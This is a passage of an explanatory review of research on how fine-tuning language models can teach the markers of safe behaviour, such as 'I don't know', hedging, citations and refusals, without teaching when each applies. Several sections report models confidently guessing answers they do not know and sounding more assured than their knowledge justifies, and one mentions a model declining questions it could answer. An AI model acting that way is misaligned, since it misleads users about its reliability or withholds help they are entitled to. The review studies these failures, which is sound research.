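# Fine-tuning that teaches the surface form of safe behaviour without its substance

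## Markers, conditions and what fine-tuning can teach

Developers turn a large language model, a computer program that continues text, into a chat assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller amount of chosen material. They do this to make the assistant safer as well as more useful. After fine-tuning, a model may answer "I don't know", hedge a doubtful claim, cite sources or refuse to help someone cause harm. Fine-tuning can teach the visible form of these behaviours without teaching when each is appropriate. A model may then say "I don't know" at a plausible rate but in response to the wrong questions, or cite a source for a statement that isn't based on it.

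### How developers train a language model

In pre-training, the first stage, a neural network processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The network's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and most of what the model can later recall about the world is stored in them during this stage. The pre-trained model writes fluently but makes a poor assistant. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that it may follow a question with an answer or with several more questions, since both are natural continuations of a text that contains a question.

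Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which researchers also call behaviour cloning, continues the same next-token training on example conversations. People, or sometimes a stronger model, write each example by pairing an instruction or question with the response a good assistant would give. Training makes that response more probable, and developers hope the pattern carries over to instructions outside the examples. If the response is "I don't know", training makes those words more probable after that question, but the example doesn't record why the writer chose them.

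In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. OpenAI (2022), in the post that introduced ChatGPT, describes a common form called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human trainers first wrote conversations for SFT, then ranked alternative responses from the model. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and RL adjusted the chat model to earn higher predicted scores. Unlike imitation, RLHF can penalise bad answers the model itself produces, but it also reinforces the scorer's mistakes.

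### Marker, condition, discrimination

Call the visible sign of a safe behaviour its *marker*, and the fact that the sign should track its *condition*.

| Behaviour | Marker | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | "I don't know" or an equivalent | The model does not know the answer, or the question has none |
| Hedging | "Probably", "I'm not certain", a stated percentage | The model's confidence in the claim is low |
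| Citation | A reference or link beside a statement | The model used the cited source to produce the statement |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that" | The request is harmful |

Here, a model knows an answer if it can produce it when asked, and does not know it if repeated prompting never produces it. Some of the conditions are easier for an outsider to check than others. A reader can usually judge from a request whether it is harmful, but cannot tell from a transcript whether the model knew the answer, how confident it was, or whether it used the source cited beside the claim.

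*Discrimination* is how much more often the marker appears when its condition holds than when it does not:

discrimination = P(marker | condition holds) − P(marker | condition does not hold)

It equals 1 when the marker appears in every case where it should and in no others. It equals 0 when the marker carries no information about the condition, as when a model always abstains or never does.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and two fine-tuned versions of it each say "I don't know" 40 times. Both have the same marker count, but they differ in discrimination, which is the rate of "I don't know" on unknown questions minus the rate on known ones. The first version says it on exactly the 40 unknown questions, so its discrimination is 40/40 − 0/60 = 1. The second says it at random, on 24 known questions and 16 unknown ones, so its discrimination is 16/40 − 24/60 = 0.

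Counting mistakes can also mislead. Suppose that every guess at an unknown answer is wrong. Before fine-tuning, the model answered all 100 questions and made 40 errors. The random abstainer makes 24 errors, two fifths fewer, but it answers only 60 questions, so its error rate is still 40 per cent. It also withholds 24 answers that the model got right before fine-tuning.

### What the writer of an example cannot see

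The original reason to expect trouble is that the right response depends on what the model knows, which the labeller writing the example responses cannot see. Suppose a labeller answers a question correctly and without hedging. This trains a model that already knows the answer to state what it knows, but the same text can teach a model that doesn't know the answer to produce something specific and confident anyway. Similarly, an example that reads "I don't know" suits a model that lacks the answer but teaches one that has it to withhold it.

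Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, put an early version of this in general terms, for any agent that imitates demonstrations. A demonstrator who knows more than the model seldom needs to stop and ask for information. The imitator copies that low rate of asking, although it needs to ask more often. Write *x* for the demonstrator's action and *h* for the information the demonstrator had and the model lacks. The imitator, which cannot condition on *h*, reproduces the overall probability of each action:

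P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here P(h) is the model's estimate of how likely each *h* is. Sampling from this sum is the same as picking one *h* with probability P(h) and then acting as if that *h* had been observed.

Suppose a labeller knows that a ship sank in 1912 and states the year without hedging, while the model gives 1912 a probability of 70 per cent and 1913 a probability of 30 per cent. If the model imitates the labeller perfectly, it writes "1912" in seven answers out of ten and "1913" in three, and never hedges, because the labeller never did. This overconfidence is a result of training working as designed. Gao thought the worst part of this failure was that the model will "silently roll the dice" and give no sign that anything was missing.

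A mismatch also arises when the model knows more than its demonstrator. The model will then gather information it does not need and match the demonstrator's poorer decision. The mismatch can also be in skill. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates will use a calculator too seldom.

When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI gave the same reason for the model's plausible but wrong answers: in supervised training, "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows", but demonstrators can only draw on what they themselves know. The launch post also reports two problems in which the marker appears without its condition. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly, and the model could claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rewording.

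John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, developed the argument in a 2023 talk on truthfulness. According to The Decoder, he described a pre-trained network as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph. Suppose the training examples pair a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph already contains this fact, the model learns to give correct answers. Now suppose they pair a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the graph lacks this fact, the model learns to answer without knowing, and so to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. Both training answers are true, so checking the examples for accuracy would not catch the problem.

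Schulman's remedy used both methods. Behaviour cloning (SFT) can teach a model the markers: expressing uncertainty, challenging a false premise or admitting an error. It does not teach the conditions, meaning *when* to do these things, so Schulman assigned that part to RL.

The plan depends on the model having some usable signal of its own ignorance. Schulman had argued in an earlier interview on the podcast TalkRL that it does. Pre-training rewards calibration, which means that of the next tokens to which a model gives a probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent turn out to be right. Schulman inferred that models also have the information needed to express uncertainty about whole answers, though getting them to use it was difficult in practice. The ship example fits this account, because the 70–30 split reflects the doubt that the wording of the answer omits.

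Goldberg, who credits Schulman's talk, limits the claim to questions that the model must answer from its own stored knowledge. It does not cover creative writing or tasks in which the answer should come from a supplied text. When an SFT example contains an answer the model does not know, Goldberg argues that the model may either memorise that one question and answer, which does no harm and little good, or generalise and learn to make things up. Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", which is too strong, because the harm follows only if the model generalises from such examples. How far it does so is an empirical question, which Gekhman and colleagues later tested directly.

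Goldberg argues that adding "I don't know" examples does not solve the problem. A developer who cannot see what the model knows can still train it to decline certain kinds of questions, such as questions about people. But this ties "I don't know" to a topic, which Goldberg calls a very weak proxy for ignorance. Training on a stronger model's answers is no better, because the weaker model may learn to abstain wherever the stronger one lacked the answer, including on questions the weaker model could have answered.

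One reader replied to Goldberg's note with counter-evidence from the paper on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. A figure in that paper shows fewer hallucinations after SFT than in the base model or after RL. The objection is fair but limited, because the figure counts invented details on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, which Goldberg's argument leaves aside. Another reader noted that SFT's advantage over RL held only for the largest model.

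RL does not automatically attach the marker to its condition either. Gao expected RL to favour calibration, because a consistently over- or underconfident agent earns less reward, but only where the reward captures what the designer cares about. The reward models of 2023 fell well short of that. By The Decoder's account, Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's reward models predicted which of two answers was better without a good measure of how much better, and that labellers sometimes lacked the information to verify a statement and approved what sounded right. In the abstract of another talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the aim and the result. Excess optimisation can also produce new markers. Lambert's lecture slides on RLHF list uninformative hedging and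 the phrase "As an AI language model…" among the recurring signatures of early chat models that had been over-optimised.

### Style, knowledge and the same weights

Schulman had predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) created such models by fine-tuning open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of these models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

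But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 after the imitation training. ChatGPT scored 31. The model's style, meanwhile, became more like ChatGPT's. GPT-4, acting as judge, found an authoritative tone in 57 per cent of the untuned model's outputs and 98 per cent of the most heavily trained imitator's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also did so 13 per cent of the time, the imitator 81 per cent, and a second sample from ChatGPT 83 per cent.

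The drop from 17 to 10 probably overstates the loss of knowledge, because the test requires an exact match with the reference answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a tension between conversational training data and benchmarks of this type. Imitation raised the same model's score to 22 when they trained it on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers. The models are small and old by current standards, and the result now matters mainly as history. Training on conversational data made the models sound much more confident without making them more accurate, and raters without specialist knowledge largely failed to notice the lack of improvement.

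In the same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) published *LIMA*, which drew a more hopeful conclusion from the idea that fine-tuning mostly teaches style. Their *superficial alignment hypothesis* holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that alignment (training it to behave as its developers intend) teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, and human judges found its responses as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of comparisons.

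Thirteen of the 1,000 examples showed a full or partial refusal. On 30 sensitive test prompts, the model responded safely to 80 per cent, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse where the malice was implicit. Evidently, a handful of examples had taught it the form of a refusal. The weaker results on implicit malice would be expected if its refusals depended more on alarming words than on harm, though 30 prompts are far too few to establish that. Measuring how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones would also require its refusal rate on harmless requests.

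The superficial alignment hypothesis remains contested. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early studies showed only that superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree, which leaves open how much of alignment is superficial. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) trace much of the dispute to loose terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that uses a pre-trained model to reach a given score on a task. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction-following tasks, and for some of these a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance.

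Even a strong version of the hypothesis would not show that fine-tuning can teach only the marker. If a pre-trained model already has an internal signal for when it does not know something, fine-tuning might need no more information to connect "I don't know" to that signal than to connect it to a topic. The labeller's problem is that ordinary examples do not specify which connection to make.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, raises a more general objection. SFT and RLHF update the same parameters that encode a model's knowledge and skills, so they produce a different model rather than adding a layer of manners over an unchanged one. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. Its official app adds removable filters, but part of the model's political censorship is in its weights, and a sensitive sub-question in a mixed prompt can make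 the model abandon step-by-step reasoning. Independent groups later removed much of the censorship by further fine-tuning or by editing weights, while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

Lin's argument comes with a case study, but the evidence is mixed. The trained behaviour was not cleanly separable from the rest of the model, yet others could remove much of it without ruining what remained. The location of a change is also a poor guide to its size, since a few kilobytes of adjustment can be spread over every weight in a network. The objection is stronger against Schulman's picture, in which a function reads from a fixed graph of facts. Another reader of Goldberg's note observed that fine-tuning that updates all the weights can alter the graph as well. The *Solo* example might then add the film's title to the graph without teaching the model to guess.

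## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how much harm comes from training examples like the *Solo* one, whose answers the model does not know. They first established which facts a pre-trained model knew, then fine-tuned copies of it on data with different numbers of facts it did not know. The model was PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in a family of Google models.

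The facts came from EntityQuestions, a data set built from the public database Wikidata. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relation. For example, the fact linking Paris to France through "located in" becomes the question "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". The model had to answer without any text to consult.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

A model may answer a question correctly after one prompt and wrongly after another, so a single attempt is a poor test of knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues therefore asked each question with ten different prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen questions of the same kind and their answers. For every prompt they recorded one greedy answer, where the model picks the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers to sort each fact into one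 of four categories.

| Category | Rule | Example question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are correct | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist |
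| Unknown | No answer of either kind is correct | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County |

About 36 per cent of the facts in EntityQuestions were Unknown, and the other three categories held between 17 and 24 per cent each. The Unknown label proved reliable, since even after fine-tuning, no version of the model answered more than 3.2 per cent of the Unknown test questions correctly. An answer had to match the reference exactly to count as correct, but in a manual check of 100 answers marked wrong, 90 really were wrong. The other 10 were paraphrases or gave more or less detail than the reference.

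### Slow to learn, then harmful

Every training set contained 6,142 examples with the same mix of relations. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown examples from none to all. They trained each copy for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point it gave the training answer to every training question. They call this point convergence. They also recorded results at early stopping, the epoch at which accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes.

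Accuracy on new questions fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, and it fell much further at convergence than at early stopping. This drop could have come from a lack of Known examples (the other three categories together) rather than harm from Unknown ones, because in a data set of fixed size, more of one means fewer of the other. To separate the two effects, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each mixture and trained on the rest. At early stopping the deletion made almost no difference, so the Unknown examples had neither helped nor hurt much. At convergence, models trained on the filtered sets were clearly more accurate, and their advantage grew with the share of Unknown examples removed. These models lost very little accuracy when trained for all 50 epochs.

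The learning curves explain the difference. The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones, and at early stopping it had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown. The harm came later, as it learned the rest. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern by fitting a straight-line formula to the results after every epoch of every mixture:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

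For a data set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6 per cent, if the model has learned only the Known half. Once it has learned both halves, the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4 per cent. In the actual run with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0 per cent at early stopping to 38.8 at convergence. Both predictions are about 2.4 points too low, but the predicted fall almost exactly matches the actual fall of 4.2 points. This is evidence only of a good fit, because this run was among those used to estimate the coefficients.

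Gekhman and colleagues also tested the model on seven relations that they had left out of the training data, such as who founded an organisation or who wrote a book. Learning Unknown answers to questions like "Where is this place located?" lowered accuracy on these relations too, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for the relations in the training data. The corresponding formula has the same form but smaller coefficients, 3.2 for Known examples and −3.0 for Unknown.

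In another experiment, each training set came from a single category. The table gives percentage accuracy at early stopping and then at convergence.

| Training set | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
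| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

These scores look low partly because a third of the test questions were Unknown, which put the practical ceiling near 67 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the model had given the right greedy answer to every HighlyKnown question under all ten prompts. After 50 passes through Unknown facts (the Unknown row), it got 44 per cent of the HighlyKnown questions wrong. These questions made up just under a quarter of the test, and the loss of accuracy on them accounts for about 9 of the 11.7 points by which total accuracy fell between early stopping and convergence.

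### Why half-known facts made the best training set

The model trained only on MaybeKnown facts scored about three points higher overall than the one trained only on HighlyKnown facts. It did nearly ten points better on MaybeKnown questions and almost as well on HighlyKnown ones. MaybeKnown examples train the model to produce answers that it has stored but often fails to give, whereas it already gives HighlyKnown answers reliably. This skill carried over to other MaybeKnown facts. The natural mixture did about as well when training was stopped early, so a training set needs to include MaybeKnown facts but need not consist entirely of them.

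Gekhman and colleagues see this as evidence against the strongest reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis, on which fine-tuning teaches only style and format. The single-category training sets all had the same question-and-answer format and were the same size, about six times as large as LIMA's. If fine-tuning taught only the format, these sets should have produced equally good models. Gekhman and colleagues accept the hypothesis's claim that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, but conclude that fine-tuning also changes how well the model uses that knowledge. The experiment supports this conclusion, at least for recalling facts.

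Training on MaybeKnown facts can make a model less reliable on facts it already knew well, which average accuracy can hide. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, sorted about 169,000 facts into the same four categories for Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned the model on only the MaybeKnown facts, and then sorted all the facts again. About 31 per cent of the WeaklyKnown facts had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, although none had been in the training data, but about 21 per cent of the HighlyKnown facts had dropped to a lower category. With Llama 3 8B, 43 per cent of the WeaklyKnown facts moved up and 14 per cent of the HighlyKnown facts dropped. Because the test uses random prompts, some facts change category by chance whenever it is repeated, but a second test of the untuned model indicated that training caused a significant part of the movement.

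### What the accuracy score measures

Gekhman and colleagues measured hallucination by test accuracy. The training and test questions shared no subjects or answers, so fine-tuning could hardly teach a model the answer to an Unknown test question. A difference in accuracy between two fine-tuned models must therefore come almost entirely from questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues count an error on one of these questions as a hallucination with respect to pre-existing knowledge.

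This is narrower than Schulman's worry that a model would learn to answer without knowing. In the main experiment, the model answered every question in every condition, so fine-tuning could not reduce its abstentions, and a guess at an Unknown question scored zero regardless of the training data. The experiment detected new errors on questions whose answers the model knew before fine-tuning. According to a footnote, the model may have lost the right answer during fine-tuning, or may still hold it but produce something else. The measure does not distinguish between these cases. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the effect to forgetting.

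The experiment also used only one model, because sorting the facts alone took more than 15 million generated answers. The questions had short answers, and the training data included none of the other tasks in a normal fine-tuning mixture. Fifty passes is far more than developers typically use, though learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower gave consistent results. The results support stopping early or filtering out Unknown facts when fine-tuning a model on short factual answers. Relabelling those facts with "I don't know" also prevented the late fall in accuracy.

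### Obscure facts and shortcuts

Fine-tuning can cause this kind of harm even when the facts were in the pre-training data. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) began with a small simulated model whose pre-training data contained every fact used later. Fine-tuning it on facts that appeared rarely in that data gave accuracy about ten points lower than fine-tuning on common ones.

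They then ran a controlled test on Llama-7B. From questions about countries, sports and occupations, they kept only those with the most frequent answer of each type: "USA", "Soccer" and "Actor". They split these into a half about well-known subjects and a half about obscure ones. Both training sets taught the same three answers, one through people such as the actor Vanessa Angel and the other through people such as Edwin Wallock. The test used only questions with other answers, so a model could not score by repeating the three from training. The model trained on well-known subjects scored 44.5 per cent, compared with 37.4 per cent for the model trained on obscure ones.

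Ghosal and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortcut. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model can either recall facts about the person or guess a common occupation. If it barely knows the person, training on the answer "Actor" strengthens the guessing. The model then learns to produce an answer of the right type without recalling anything about the person, and it may do the same with people it does know.

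They proved that this can happen in a much simplified network with a single attention layer, the component that decides how much each word of the input influences the output. In this network, a fact's *salience* is the strength of the stored link between its subject and its answer. Each training example changes the attention that the network pays to the subject in proportion to

relevance of the subject − relevance of the question type

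where relevance measures how far a word's stored associations would push the output towards the correct answer. The difference is positive for a well-stored fact, and attention to the subject grows. For a poorly stored fact it can be negative, and attention shifts to the words that mark the question type. Since those words are the same in every question of that type, the shift affects all subjects at once. The stored links can remain intact while the network stops using them.

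The attention patterns in Llama-7B matched this account. After training on obscure subjects, the model attended less to the names in the questions. The account also explains why, on two larger question sets, training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the well-known half. Well-stored facts push attention back towards the subject, so a moderate number of them can offset the obscure ones. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, Llama-7B scored 61.4 per cent after training on the more familiar half, 55.6 after the less familiar half and 58.8 after the whole set. The gap remained even though Ghosal and colleagues chose the best stopping point separately for each training set.

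Ghosal and colleagues' preference for the best-known facts seems to conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' result favouring MaybeKnown facts. The two may be compatible, since the more popular half of a data set could include many MaybeKnown facts, but Ghosal and colleagues did not sort their facts into Gekhman and colleagues' categories.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented the facts for tighter control. They made up 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They further pre-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2,000 of these biographies and withheld the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on all four types of fact, drawing one type entirely from the withheld people. After three epochs, a realistic length of training, accuracy on questions about that type had fallen by more than half,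 even though the test covered people whose biographies were in the pre-training data.

The concentration of unknown facts mattered more than their number. As long as some known examples of a type remained in the training data, accuracy on that type fell only gradually at first. When Dang and colleagues removed the known examples, even a few unknown ones reduced accuracy severely. The order of the examples also mattered. A model performed nearly as well as one trained only on known facts if it saw the unknown facts first and the known ones last, with the known ones making up 20 per cent of the data. Shuffling the same examples worked less well. Attention to people's names fell and recovered along with accuracy, as the shortcut account would predict. Most of these experiments used a very small model, but the main findings also held in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

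### Other models and longer answers

Other models show the same pattern. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024), LLaMA-7B did best after training on known facts, less well after a mixture and worst after unknown ones. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, repeated the EntityQuestions comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. At convergence, the model trained on known facts scored 38.5 per cent and the one trained on unknown facts scored 24.8. Early stopping helped much less than it had with PaLM 2-S, leaving a gap of 12 points.

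Gong and colleagues also found limits to the effect. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU questions, which differ greatly in form and content from the training data. On EntityQuestions, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the weaker model's score to 39.0 per cent and the stronger model's to 42.2, which cut the gap from nearly 14 points to about 3. This overstates the narrowing somewhat, because they reported the set of examples that worked best for the weaker model. Even so, a few examples cannot supply thousands of lost facts, so much of the missing knowledge must still have been in the network.

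Chat assistants mostly write paragraphs, and a paragraph can mix known and unknown facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to such paragraphs, using Qwen 3 4B and a public set of conversations written by volunteers. They split each response into separate claims, had another model write five questions about each claim, and checked whether the untuned model could consistently recall it. By this test, about a fifth of the factual claims in the data were unknown to the model, so ordinary instruction data contains a good deal of unfamiliar material.

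They then built three training sets in which 100, 50 or 0 per cent of these factual claims were known. All three sets used the same prompts and contained 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions. Each resulting model wrote 500 short biographies of real people.

| Known claims in training | Share of claims supported by evidence | Supported claims in total | Abstentions out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
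| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training on known claims made the biographies more reliable, but the model wrote far fewer of them, so some of the gain probably comes from skipping the people it knew least about. The harm grew in a straight line for PaLM 2-S, but here the results for 50 and 0 per cent are nearly the same. The responses in the fully known set also contained more claims on average, which Becker and colleagues did not control for.

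The abstention column is the most relevant to whether a model learns to say "I don't know" when it does not know. All three models saw 302 abstentions in training, yet one abstained 214 times and another 4 times. A likely reason is that in the first training set the model knew every claim in the answers, so the examples it had to answer differed from those it had to abstain on by whether it knew the facts. The other two sets also trained the model to give answers full of claims it did not know, which blurred that difference. If so, what a model learns from "I don't know" examples depends partly on the other answers in the training data.

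Meta had already adopted this principle for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites Gekhman and colleagues for the principle that post-training should align a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The developers took passages from the pre-training data, had Llama 3 write factual questions about them, and sampled its answers to see what it could recall. They then trained it to answer the questions it had knowledge about and decline those it was unsure of. This shows that a major developer took the finding seriously, but it is not an independent test of the finding.

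A more recent study, *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 18 models, including seven pairs of a general model and a version adapted to scientific text. Each model wrote paragraphs on 2,500 scientific concepts and then supplied references. The scientific models did slightly worse overall. The median share of claims supported by survey articles was 0.63 for the scientific models and 0.67 for the general ones. Real references were rarer in all seven scientific models than in their general counterparts. However, the study did not test the effect of fine-tuning on facts the models did not know.

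Abu Ahmad and colleagues also report that, on average, the scientific models wrote more assertively while assigning lower probabilities to their own words. This would be a clear case of models sounding more confident than their knowledge justifies, but the difference in assertiveness is only about 0.03 on a six-point scale, and only three of the seven pairs show both changes. In the three pairs of larger models, the scientific version assigned higher probabilities to its words. The fact-checking is also uncertain, because the automatic score based on survey articles agreed with human judges barely more often than chance.

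The comparison cannot show that unknown facts caused the decline, because nobody measured which scientific facts the general models already knew, and the pairs differ in many other ways. Some of the scientific models had further pre-training on textbooks or papers before their fine-tuning, and one is designed to work with a search system. Abu Ahmad and colleagues say that their result reflects current practice as a whole and not any single cause. The result still counts against the assumption that training on accurate scientific text makes a model more accurate about science.

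## Whether the model learned to guess or forgot what it knew

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly, but the accuracy scores don't show which of three competing explanations is right. Schulman's *habit* explanation is that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. The *capacity* explanation is that a network has room for only so many facts, so new ones push out old ones. The *interference* explanation is that learning a new fact disturbs stored facts that the network represents in a similar way.

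Only the habit explanation makes this a case of learning form without function. A model should state an answer as fact only when it knows the answer, and the habit would lead it to do so even when it doesn't. Under the other two explanations, the model has lost some facts or can no longer recall them, so it would get questions about them wrong even if its tendency to answer had not changed.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments designed to separate three possible explanations. A general habit of answering should do the same damage whatever the new facts look like. A capacity limit should cause widespread damage that grows with the number of new facts. Interference should mainly affect facts about similar things. More than one explanation could apply to the same model.

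### Learning the task without losing facts

Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt the EntityQuestions experiment with a small open model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts about places and creative works, and measured forgetting on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. Within two epochs the model had learned the question-and-answer format and got 93 per cent of the held-out questions right. Its accuracy on the held-out questions then fell by about 15 points as it learned the Unknown facts.

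One way to prevent the loss is selective freezing, which updates only some of the weights. The network alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers process each position separately and store much of the model's factual knowledge.

| Weights updated | Unknown training facts learned | Known training facts correct | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
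| Attention layers only | 1% | 95% | 93% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 99.7% | 78% |
| All | 95% | 99% | 78% |
| All, with no unknown facts in training | – | 99.9% | 96% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the task but almost none of the new facts, and it did little harm. Updating part of each feed-forward layer had an intermediate effect. The model learned 24 per cent of the unknown facts and answered 88 per cent of the held-out questions correctly. The model therefore lost more accuracy when it learned more new facts. Training only the attention layers may be less dependable than the table suggests, because an appendix to the paper contradicts these figures, stating that training all the attention weights does *not* protect known facts.

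Freezing is no help to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For that purpose, Kaplan and colleagues used *self-distillation*, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher for the later one. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a frozen copy, and then continued on the full mixture while minimising

error on the training answers + λ × difference from the frozen copy's predictions

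The second term compares the probabilities that the two versions give to every possible next token in the training examples, and λ sets how much the term counts. The model can still learn a new answer, but the term penalises changes to its other predictions. With λ = 1, the model learned 93 per cent of the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak. Four methods that restrict the weights directly ended with held-out accuracy between 80 and 83 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for self-distillation.

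The effect was smaller on ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. But this test had only 229 questions, and ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy 2.6 points below where it had started, or about six questions.

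These experiments show that learning the new facts causes the loss, which is compatible with all three explanations. A model that never learns the new facts may also never learn to guess.

### Invented towns and random identifiers

In the decisive test, Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on a single question, which country an invented place is in. Some places had names that recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned each place a real country and used training sets of a thousand to a million places. The model learned all the new facts in both conditions, so the two kinds of training differed only in the names.

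Accuracy on held-out real facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but 0 to 4 points with random identifiers, however many there were.

Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how similar the network's representation of each kind was to its representation of real cities. The network represents a name as a long list of numbers, and the similarity score is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The losses below are for 10,000 new facts for each kind of name.

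| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Changing the answers made almost no difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented ones or random labels, training on a million places with name-like names still lowered the score by 38 to 41 points, and training on a million random identifiers lowered it by about 4.

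The results fit the capacity explanation least well, because a network that lacked capacity should do worse after learning a million new facts of either kind. They also count against the explanation that the model learned a habit of answering that applies equally to all questions. Measurements inside the network support interference. Training on name-like places shifted the network's representations of held-out real places by about 11 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for training on random identifiers or on name-like places with self-distillation.

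### How Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain why similarity matters by treating the network as an associative memory, a classic model of how a network can store pairs. Each subject has a *key*, the list of numbers that represents it. The memory is a sum with one term for each stored pair of subject and answer. Given Milan's key, it produces a score for each country, and the country with the highest score is the answer.

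Learning that Bergadena is in Greece adds another term to the same sum. Its effect on a question about Milan is

change in a country's score = learning rate × push towards that country × overlap

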